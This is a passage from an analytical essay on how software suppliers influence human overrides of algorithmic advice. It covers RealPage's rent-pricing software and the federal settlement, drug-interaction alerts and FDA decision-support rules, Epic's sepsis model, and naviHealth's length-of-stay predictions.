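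In the morning, the landlord's property manager can accept the recommendation, keep yesterday's rent or override it with a different figure. The software then converts the floor plan's rent into prices for individual apartments, adjusting for factors such as the view, how long the apartment has been empty and the length of the lease.

In the system that the plaintiffs describe, keeping yesterday's rent counts as a rejection, and the manager has to justify it. Accepting the recommendation therefore takes the least effort, whereas in the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, it was easiest to leave the price alone.

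### What it took to refuse

A manager could accept recommendations for many floor plans at once but had to reject them one at a time and write a "specific business commentary" for each rejection.

RealPage allegedly told managers that they could not reject a recommended price just because they preferred another. They had to cite something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building. On its own, this advice is sound, and it is close to both the benchmark for when an override is worthwhile and the log of reasons that Koupriouchina recommended for hotels. But according to the plaintiffs, RealPage asked for reasons only from managers who refused a recommendation, so no one could tell from its records which recommendations managers had been wrong to accept.

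The explanations went to a RealPage pricing advisor. RealPage asked managers to review the recommendations by 9.30 each morning, and the advisor put agreed prices into effect within an hour. If the advisor disagreed with a rejection, the dispute went to the regional manager, usually the property manager's boss. In a training session for one client, a manager of the advisors said that an advisor would "stop the process" when a property manager disagreed with the direction of a change, for example when the property manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising.

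This makes overriding a burden for the employee even when it would earn the landlord money. Suppose a property manager believes that cutting a $2,000 rent by $20 would fill an apartment a week sooner. The extra week brings in about $460, and the cut costs $240 over a year's lease, so the landlord gains about $220. The manager may get none of that, but has to write a justification and perhaps defend it to their boss.

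Some landlords wanted this arrangement anyway. One client agreed that the checks were valuable because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion. An owner may reasonably worry that staff will cut rents too quickly when they see empty apartments. Another client complained that RealPage had made it hard to do anything but accept.

Landlords could use their own revenue managers instead of RealPage's advisors, but only if those employees passed RealPage's certification. The certification involved a course lasting several days, practice leading pricing calls and a written exam. RealPage sometimes trained staff from different landlords in the same session.

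Clients of the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change their leasing agents' commissions to match. The choice of measure can determine whether an override looks like a success. Suppose a landlord with 100 apartments can fill 95 at $2,000 a month or 92 at $2,100, and the software recommends the higher rent. A manager who overrides the software and keeps the rent at $2,000 fills three more apartments but brings in $3,200 less a month, so the override looks like a success only if the measure is occupancy. Revenue is probably the better measure for the owner, but not for the three households that would have rented at the lower price.

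### Auto-accept, even at 0%

Both systems also had auto-accept, which by default let rents change by up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords could change these limits or switch auto-accept off, but RealPage instructed its staff in internal guidance to confirm during set-up that it was on.

Another option, partial auto-accept, applied to recommendations above the limit. The complaint gives the example of a recommended 5% increase under a 4% daily limit. If the rent is $2,000, the software recommends $2,100, and partial auto-accept raises the rent to $2,080. If the software still recommends $2,100 the next day, the remaining $20 is also accepted automatically, because it is an increase of less than 1%. The limit therefore slows an increase but doesn't require anyone to approve it. With the default limits and repeated high recommendations, the rent could reach $2,160 within a week before anyone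 had to approve it.

RealPage allegedly trained its advisors to persuade reluctant landlords to switch on auto-accept with limits of 0%. At that setting, auto-accept never changes a rent, so it saves the landlord no work. The plaintiffs say the purpose was to move the discussion from whether to use auto-accept to how wide to set its limits. Internal training described building enough trust for clients to let auto-accept run with very wide limits, that is, to "accept all recommendations". Advisors were to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted.

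Some automation of this kind is defensible, since few landlords need a person to approve a $10 change. But a landlord with a well-informed manager and a building under renovation should have narrower limits than one with 300 identical apartments and a new manager. The guidance the plaintiffs quote treats wider limits as the goal for clients in general.

### How often did landlords accept?

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords nationwide accepted an average of 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The plaintiffs show that the figure rises quickly with a looser definition. The dollar amounts here are for a recommended rent of $2,000.

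| Final rent counts as accepted if it is | Largest gap on a $2,000 rent | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of the recommendation | $20 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | $50 | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | $100 | More than 85% |

RealPage could use the first row to argue that landlords made their own decisions, and the plaintiffs use the other two to argue that landlords mostly followed the software. Neither side's figures measure the software's influence well.

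The wider definitions can count a refusal as acceptance. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,080, a manager who keeps the old rent is still within 5% of the recommendation. Rents seldom change much in a day, so a landlord who ignored the software could score highly on this measure, at least until the recommendations moved further from the old rent. Even the 1% definition has this problem when the recommended change is small.

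The narrow definition can also miss the software's influence. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,900 without the software, sees a recommendation of $2,060 and settles on $2,000. RealPage would count this as a rejection because the gap is almost 3%, although the recommendation has raised the rent by $100. One RealPage employee recognised this problem and said the size of the gap was more useful than a count of acceptances and rejections. But the gap doesn't show what the manager would have charged without the recommendation either. Only a holdout test, which withholds recommendations from randomly chosen floor plans, could show that.

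Partial auto-accept also complicates the count. In the example with a 4% limit, the final rent of $2,080 is within 1% of the recommended $2,100, so RealPage would count it as accepted. With the default limit of 3%, the rent would be $2,060 and RealPage would count it as rejected, even though the landlord delegated the decision in both cases.

### Competitors' data after an override

A manager who rejected every recommendation might still have charged rents based on competitors' confidential data. The manager decided the rent for the floor plan. The software then priced each apartment for each lease length, allegedly using competitors' data again.

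One purpose of these adjustments was to spread out lease end dates. If many apartments come free in the same month, landlords have to compete harder for tenants, so the software set higher prices for leases that would end in a crowded month. For landlords who used a setting called market seasonality, which RealPage strongly recommended, the software also took account of leases ending at competing buildings. The adjustment could only raise prices, because the software did not offer a discount for leases ending in a quiet month.

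Suppose the software recommends $2,060 for a floor plan, and the manager overrides it and sets $2,000. A 12-month lease would end when many nearby apartments also become vacant, so the software quotes $2,030 for 12 months and $2,000 for 11. Despite the override, competitors' data have still added $30 to the price of a standard lease. RealPage's acceptance rate would not reflect this, because it covers only floor-plan recommendations.

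### When a supplier's customers compete with one another

RealPage had a supplier's usual reasons to want landlords to accept its rent recommendations. It charged them licence fees and told prospective clients that its access to competitors' data would help them outperform rival properties by 2–7%. Landlords who kept rejecting the recommendations would have had little reason to believe that claim or renew their licences.

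It also had a less usual reason, which is that many of its customers were competing for the same tenants. Suppose two landlords each have 100 apartments, and 180 renters are looking for one. If both charge the same rent, they get 90 renters each. If one charges $1,900 and the other $2,000, the cheaper one fills all its apartments and the other gets the remaining 80 renters. Their monthly revenues are:

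| | B charges $2,000 | B charges $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2,000 | A $180,000, B $180,000 | A $160,000, B $190,000 |
| A charges $1,900 | A $190,000, B $160,000 | A $171,000, B $171,000 |

A and B each earn more by cutting their rent, whatever the other does. But if both cut, each earns $9,000 a month less than if neither had, and the renters save $18,000. A supplier that works only for A should tell it to override a recommendation of $2,000. A supplier that works for both may prefer that neither overrides it, because its customers earn most as a group when they don't undercut each other. "Accept the recommendation" could then be bad advice for each landlord individually but profitable for them as a group, at the renters' expense.

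The plaintiffs quote a RealPage vice president who said that if enough landlords used the software they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". They also allege that at least 683 zip codes each had a pricing advisor who handled properties managed by different landlords. If such an advisor talks a manager out of a rent cut, the advisor may be protecting another client in the same zip code.

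Competing landlords allegedly also shared their settings directly. In January 2018, Willow Bridge's director of revenue management asked her counterpart at Greystar how the company used auto-accept. Greystar's director sent its standard daily and weekly limits and the days auto-accept ran, and later testified that Willow Bridge's director was a "colleague". A landlord can tell from such limits how fast a competitor's rents can rise without anyone's approval.

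Discouraging rent cuts also has an innocent explanation. If property managers tend to panic over empty apartments, a landlord gains from restraining them even when no competitor uses the same software. Evidence that RealPage pressed managers to accept its recommendations fits both explanations. The use of competitors' confidential data and the remarks about moving in unison are harder to explain innocently.

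### Did RealPage's advice change?

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, drew wide attention to the software in October 2022, and renters soon began to sue. A low acceptance rate then became useful to RealPage, because landlords who reject half the recommendations do not look like members of a price-fixing scheme. In its public defence, RealPage has stressed that landlords are free to refuse recommendations.

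The plaintiffs framed their case so that this defence would not defeat it. They accept that landlords might not follow every recommendation. They allege an agreement to share data and to use the software as RealPage designed it, and a landlord could keep that agreement while rejecting many individual prices.

The contrast between RealPage's public defence and what it allegedly told its advisors and clients does not by itself show that its advice changed over time. The complaint gives no dates for most of the guidance it quotes on acceptance, and landlords could always reject a recommendation, so RealPage could have both urged them to accept and pointed out their freedom to refuse in the same year. The published acceptance rate is a single average for six and a half years, most of them before the lawsuits. Separate figures for the periods before and after October 2022 would show whether landlords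 began to refuse more often. RealPage may also have used its narrow 1% definition long before it was useful in court.

The available evidence suggests that RealPage changed its public emphasis before it changed the product. In January 2025, more than two years after the first lawsuits, the plaintiffs still described the written justifications and the escalation of disputes as current practice. If they were right, RealPage was defending itself by citing landlords' freedom to refuse its recommendations while its product discouraged them from refusing.

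### What the settlement changes

The settlement that the Justice Department proposed on 24 November 2025 does require changes to the product. It involves no admission of wrongdoing and no financial penalties, according to RealPage's statement, which Williams (2025) reported. The main terms on overriding correspond closely to the allegations:

| What the plaintiffs allege | What the settlement requires |
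|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with preset limits | Each user must set their own limits |
| Managers had to justify rejections, and advisors could escalate them | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede rejections, but landlords may keep records of their reasons |
| Advisors pressed landlords to accept | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting, or its own staff for getting them to accept |
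| Recommendations could go above the market range but not below it | Users must be able to allow both to the same extent |
| Competitors' confidential data affected rents even after an override | RealPage must stop using such data to generate prices, with narrow exceptions |

Before the fourth change, if competing buildings charged between $1,800 and $2,200, the software might have recommended $2,310 but would never have gone below $1,800. Now a landlord who allows recommendations up to 5% above the range must also be able to allow them up to 5% below it, down to $1,710. Limits on how far a recommendation can move from one day to the next must also be the same in both directions, and the landlord chooses the percentage.

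RealPage can still train its models on competitors' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. It can also keep its pricing advisors, who may discuss rents and software settings with individual landlords. They may not pass on other owners' confidential data, and must confirm every year, under penalty of perjury, that they haven't. They can still suggest the old limits of 3% and 8%, provided the landlord sets them. The ban on impeding rejections is broad, but the settlement does not specify whether calling a manager's boss counts. The rule against rewarding staff for acceptances may have more effect in practice, since it removes one of the advisors' reasons to press for them.

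The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage checks compliance for three years, which can be extended by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the software's code and interview staff, which is far better access than an outside researcher would have. But the monitor's annual reports go to the government and are mostly confidential, and the settlement does not require the monitor to find out whether rejecting recommendations helps or hurts landlords. Landlords will therefore learn little from the process about how often to override.

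### Objections and remaining suits

The Justice Department received eight public comments on the settlement, including *Closing Costs*, a critical commentary from the nonprofit American Antitrust Institute (2026). The department stood by the terms in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published in May, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement the same month (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The approval is only a limited endorsement, because courts reviewing such settlements consider whether the terms fall within the reaches of the public interest, not whether they are the best available.

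The government has also settled with some of the landlords. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed in July, bars the company from using another firm's software that requires it to accept recommended rents or rewards it financially for doing so. Willow Bridge may still use products that comply with the RealPage settlement, but any other supplier must certify that its product meets the required standards. RealPage's competitors therefore have a reason to follow similar rules even though nobody has sued them in this case. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a similar certification requirement for Pinnacle, another landlord, in a settlement filed in September. The case against the remaining landlords was still open then.

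Renters have recovered much larger sums from landlords through their class action in Nashville. The court has approved the settlements, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals* describes them as agreements with multiple landlords. LivCor, one of the landlords in the federal case, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

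RealPage still faces claims from several states. It argues that its settlement with the federal government makes those claims moot, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is separately suing RealPage and several landlords. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for the jury trial.

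## Clinical warnings and predictions: the clinician is told to decide

RealPage's reason to stress its customers' freedom to refuse was strongest after renters began to sue. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, predictions or recommendations about a patient. Its suppliers were already saying in the 2000s that the clinician decides.

Suppliers still say that the clinician decides. Judy Faulkner is the chief executive of Epic, which supplies electronic health records to hundreds of US hospitals. In a podcast interview, she described software that compares a doctor's diagnosis with the records of similar patients. It might report that 55% of 32,500 such patients got one diagnosis and only 0.2% got the one the doctor chose. According to Awesome Capital's *Epic CEO AI can be gamed in healthcare* (2026), she said this is "not telling the physician to change anything".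 A doctor who sees those figures will probably feel some pressure to reconsider, but the doctor still makes the decision and takes the blame if it is a bad one.

### Drug-interaction alerts

The oldest clinical warnings in wide use concern drugs that are dangerous together. The supplier provides a database of harmful combinations. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other medicines and shows a warning if it finds a listed combination. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning.

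Many of these warnings are useless to the doctor who sees them. The dose may be too low to cause trouble, or the doctor may already be monitoring the patient's blood. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, explained in HealthExec's *Q&A* that most systems do not separate urgent from trivial information, so clinicians start to ignore all of it. This is called alert fatigue. Studies published by 2016 found that doctors ignored up to 95% of drug-interaction alerts. That figure doesn't show how many alerts they were wrong to ignore. If 95 of every 100 alerts are useless, a doctor would be right to override those 95, but alert fatigue may lead the doctor to override the other five too.

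Suppliers face little risk from a useless warning, because it wastes a few seconds of a doctor's time and nobody sues over that. But if they omit a warning, an injured patient's lawyer can point to the exact alert that would have prevented the harm.

Suppose a system shows 1,000 warnings, 20 of them about real dangers, and doctors who are tired of the interruptions override 10 of those 20. The supplier then removes 800 warnings, including one about a real danger. With fewer interruptions, doctors override only 4 of the 19 remaining warnings about real dangers. Five patients are now harmed instead of ten. But the supplier had warned doctors about all ten, and it gave no warning about one of the five.

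Kesselheim and colleagues' *Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce "alert fatigue"* (2011) reports that suppliers sharply limit changes to their alerts because they fear liability. Doctors can dismiss any single warning, but their hospital may be unable to switch off one they always dismiss. Kesselheim and colleagues analysed product liability principles and earlier research, and concluded that fewer, better-targeted warnings would not carry a high risk of litigation for suppliers, hospitals or doctors. If the researchers are right, suppliers are wasting doctors' time to avoid a modest legal risk. That risk may still deter suppliers, because the hospital gets most of the benefit of fewer warnings.

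Ridgely and Greenberg wrote in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012) that the market had not solved the problem of excessive drug-interaction warnings, which they had already described in RAND's *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011). They also noted that electronic systems generally keep a better audit trail than paper. A doctor who overrides a warning may therefore leave evidence for a malpractice case, even after dismissing the previous fifty for good reasons.

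Kesselheim and colleagues recommended stronger government regulation, and international guidelines that highlight the most important warnings. The United States has since moved toward less regulation. Under a 2016 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some decision support as a medical device. Current guidance from the FDA (2026) exempts drug-interaction warnings if they draw on approved drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources and let clinicians review their basis. These conditions do not limit how many warnings a supplier may show.

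### Contracts and the learned intermediary

Software can also harm a patient when no doctor has ignored a warning, for example if its database omits an interaction. Ross Koppel and David Kreda argued in a 2009 commentary in the medical journal JAMA that suppliers had made themselves virtually "liability-free" in such cases. According to Respiratory Therapy's *HIT Manufacturers Deserve More Liability for Medical Errors*, they objected that clinicians and hospitals carried all the liability even when following the supplier's instructions.

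Suppliers relied partly on "hold harmless" clauses, in which the customer agrees not to hold the supplier responsible for errors or defects in its software. They also relied on the learned intermediary rule from drug law. A drug company that adequately warns doctors about a drug's risks usually does not have to warn each patient, because the doctor is an expert who stands between the company and the patient. Software suppliers argued that they cannot practise medicine and only make a tool, so clinicians are much better placed to spot its errors. KevinMD's *Health medical risk management* (2010) quotes Koppel's explanation of this argument.

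This argument works better for drugs than for software. A doctor who knows that a drug can cause bleeding can watch for it. But if an interaction is missing from the software's database, the screen shows no warning, just as it would for a safe combination, and a doctor who doesn't know about the gap can't tell the difference from the screen. The doctor has the expertise but not the relevant fact, much like the operators in Elish's account of Three Mile Island.

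Penn Medicine's *Questioning why healthcare* reports that Koppel and Kreda wanted professional bodies to oppose such blanket clauses, and Congress to give suppliers safety responsibilities like those of carmakers. They also wanted legal standards that made it easier to disclose software faults. One professional body, the American Medical Informatics Association, soon called hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011).

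A response on The Health Care Blog was that a supplier's draft contract is only a starting point for negotiation. Initial contracts might limit the supplier's liability for injury and death, and state that the software was no substitute for professional judgement. In many, the supplier also declined to guarantee that the clinical content was accurate. A large hospital group can negotiate such terms more easily than a small practice. These accounts are about 15 years old, and hospitals may have won better terms since.

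### The FDA boundary

The 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, gave suppliers a further reason to leave decisions to clinicians. Software that counts as a medical device can need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale. To stay outside that category, decision support must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
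3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition requires more than a disclaimer. FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language which data the software needs, how they developed the algorithm and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. One of FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent and the doctor chooses from a list of options, but the program still counts as a device because the supplier does not adequately disclose which data it used or which variables influenced the recommendation.

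FDA published its first final guidance on these conditions in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA treated that as a device function and expected a list of options or complete information for the doctor to consider. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that a specific output or directive still fails the third condition under the new guidance. But FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA gives examples of "clinically appropriate" but does not define it.

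The new guidance also no longer strictly bars risk scores, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now escape enforcement, though one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours cannot.

FDA used to count urgency against software under the third condition. It now does so under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained on FDA's behalf in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged and notes that FDA still has not said when a decision counts as urgent.

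Under these rules, a supplier benefits from saying that the clinician decides. Suppose two companies sell software that picks an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history. One offers the drug for the doctor to consider and explains the choice, while the other instructs the doctor to give it. The first company can probably avoid device regulation and the second cannot, even if both programs always pick the same drug. Several of FDA's acceptable examples specify that a clinician should review, revise and finalise the output, and suppliers can copy that wording. FDA asks what the supplier intends the software to do. It says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally require proof that clinicians review the output in practice.

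Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, criticized the distinction in 2022. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, he says FDA was trying to separate "too self-confident" software from more tentative software, as if doctors had to obey the first kind. Doctors can ignore both kinds, but wording can affect how often they do, and FDA cites automation bias as a reason for its approach.

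Careful wording does not always keep software from being regulated as a device. FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that at least 350,000 US adults who develop it die each year. In April 2026, FDA cleared a sepsis warning system from Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of Johns Hopkins University research. The company calls it the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it. If that is correct, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model without an equivalent clearance. FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency can choose when to enforce the underlying law.

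Suppliers leave the final decision to the clinician even when FDA has cleared the device. FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) gives the official description of this type of device, which says that clinicians should not use it as the sole determining factor in assessing sepsis.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it regularly. Each hospital chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

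Epic's fact sheet gave the model a score of 76–83% on a standard measure of accuracy. The measure is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so guessing would get 50%. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 63%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the threshold they used, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

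Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also said they had skipped the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The low threshold could explain the false alarms, but not the missed cases, because a higher threshold would have missed even more. It also cannot explain the 63%, which is measured across all possible thresholds. Tuning might have improved how staff responded to alerts. But the model's first version used fixed weights for patients' data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so a hospital could not adjust them to its own patients.

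A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers were predicting different things. The study's lead author said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, was imprecise and not useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing", according to Tech Brew's *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse reported* (2021). Even a correct alert may not be worth reading if it arrives after the doctor has begun treatment.

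Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the model's first version scored from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A hospital that relied on Epic's published figures, or on another hospital's good results, could therefore have been badly misled.

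Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. It scored 82–92% on the same measure of accuracy. Epic had reported 83–86%, so the supplier's claim held up this time. The first version, which ran silently in the background, scored 65–84% and did worse than the second at every site.

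To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

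Epic's advice to tune the model is sound. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get many more false alarms.

The last two columns differ partly because the model can alert many times for the same patient, and partly because some patients develop sepsis more than 12 hours after an alert. The model produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours, so a clinician with perfect judgement would conclude after 95–97% of alerts that sepsis was not imminent. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts in the researchers' simulation, but most of the remaining ones were false alarms.

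The researchers did not test whether the model saved lives. They also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so alerts that prompted doctors to place those orders could have made the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Paying hospitals to adopt it

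Epic does not charge for the sepsis model and has paid hospitals that adopt its predictive tools. Its Honor Roll programme, begun in 2017, rewards customers for using its algorithms and making other technical upgrades. A 2021 STAT News investigation found payments of up to $1 million, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). In 2018, three years before its researchers published their criticism, Michigan Medicine received a $440,000 credit on its Epic invoices, according to *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (University of Michigan, 2018).

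Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard's health law policy centre, worried that Epic would boast about adoption rates it had in effect paid for. Epic replied that the programme is voluntary and encourages features that help save lives. It said hospitals had to use a sepsis prediction model to qualify, but could choose Epic's, a rival's or one they had built themselves. That answers much of the charge that Epic paid hospitals to choose its model, though a hospital that already keeps its records in Epic's software would still probably find Epic's free model the easiest way to qualify.

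The payments continued in 2026, when FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia $418,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026). The criteria now cover eight areas, including ease of use, finance and patient experience. A separate programme, Gold Stars, scores how many of Epic's features a hospital has set up and how thoroughly staff use them, but it pays nothing. Faulkner told customers that hospitals with more stars do better financially, but cautioned that Epic could not say the stars were the cause.

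Epic can therefore encourage hospitals to adopt its tools while telling clinicians to judge each alert themselves. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert does the supplier almost no harm, unlike a hotel manager who overrides a price, and the hospital still counts as a user. Dismissals hurt Epic only when they are so frequent that the hospital gives up on the model. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that this happened with the first version, which sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off.

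Epic's advice did not clearly follow a change in its incentives. In 2021 it was already telling hospitals to validate and tune the model, and that advice also served as a defence against bad results. The second version let hospitals train the model locally. A supplier would make that change if it took the criticism seriously, but also if it wanted to stop losing users.

### Can clinicians use the freedom to decide?

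At the model's current accuracy, leaving the treatment decision to clinicians is good for patients. If hospitals automatically treated every flagged patient, they would treat about three to seven people without sepsis for each person with it. A clinician can examine the patient and may know of another reason for a fever or fast heartbeat. In this case, Epic's interest in leaving responsibility with the clinician matches the patient's interest.

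The harder problem is the time it takes to check alerts. If each check takes five minutes, finding one case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours takes almost two hours of checking at MetroHealth and nearly three at Michigan. That may be a good use of time if it saves a life, but the staff have other patients and would have spotted some of these cases anyway. FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices because it considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review an urgent recommendation independently. For urgent alerts, that reasoning is hard to reconcile with the argument for hold-harmless clauses, which depends on clinicians being well placed to catch the software's errors.

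Clinicians also need to know when the model cannot give a reliable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's complete blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the definition of sepsis before the model could score them reliably. A nurse who does not know about this limitation could be reassured by the absence of an alert.

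Hospitals can make the decision easier by changing who receives the alerts and what happens next. In a randomised trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, MetroHealth's emergency department sent the alerts to a team of pharmacists and physicians. Epic's director of nursing says in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that outcomes improved and staff found the alerts fairly unobtrusive. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that Epic also cites published studies that found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. A mediocre model may well help if a good team responds to its alerts, but some of the improvement is then due to the team.

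CIDRAP reports that in a 2022 study of Bayesian Health's system at five hospitals, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. This comparison has the same selection problem as Marriott's, since clinicians may have acted most often on alerts for the patients who were easiest to diagnose and treat.

The hospital, not the clinician who sees the alert, chooses the model, the threshold and the team that responds. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 were still using the first. Clinicians at organisations using the first version could dismiss individual alerts but could not switch to the better version.

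## naviHealth: staff targets tied to a predicted length of stay

NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays on behalf of insurers. When one of its nurses or therapists lets a patient stay in a nursing home past the predicted discharge date, the extra days cost the company's owner money, whereas a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert costs Epic almost nothing. The users of naviHealth's prediction software are mostly its own employees, so its advice on overriding the software reached them as instructions from their employer.

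The insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare programme for older and disabled people. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, so naviHealth is an in-house supplier to UnitedHealthcare, though it also supplies rivals such as Humana. naviHealth is now called Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

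Much of the public evidence comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT published in 2023, which appear together in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

### What nH Predict predicts

The software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million past patients. It uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will be and when the patient will leave. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge called that decision "at best, speculative".

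Similar patients' past stays can be shorter or longer than those patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that length of stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. If some past patients left early because they ran out of money, their short stays lower the estimate for the next patient. If naviHealth also adds stays it cut short to the database, its predictions will seem accurate.

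NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world performance when STAT investigated, so there was no independent evidence on how often staff should depart from it. Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient would need, but complained about how managers applied it.

### Who gains from a short stay

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted for health, and the insurer keeps much of what it doesn't spend on care. NaviHealth originally offered to manage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and share the savings with the insurer.

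Suppose a day in a nursing home costs $500 and naviHealth keeps 30% of any savings. Cutting a stay from 20 days to 17 saves $1,500, of which naviHealth gets $450 and the insurer $1,050. When UnitedHealth owns both naviHealth and the insurer, it keeps the whole $1,500. A patient who needed those three days either pays the $1,500 or goes home too soon.

The government caps the profits Medicare Advantage insurers can keep, which should weaken this incentive. But the cap doesn't cover care providers, so an insurer can get around it by paying a provider it owns, as the health care analyst Spencer Perlman explained to STAT.

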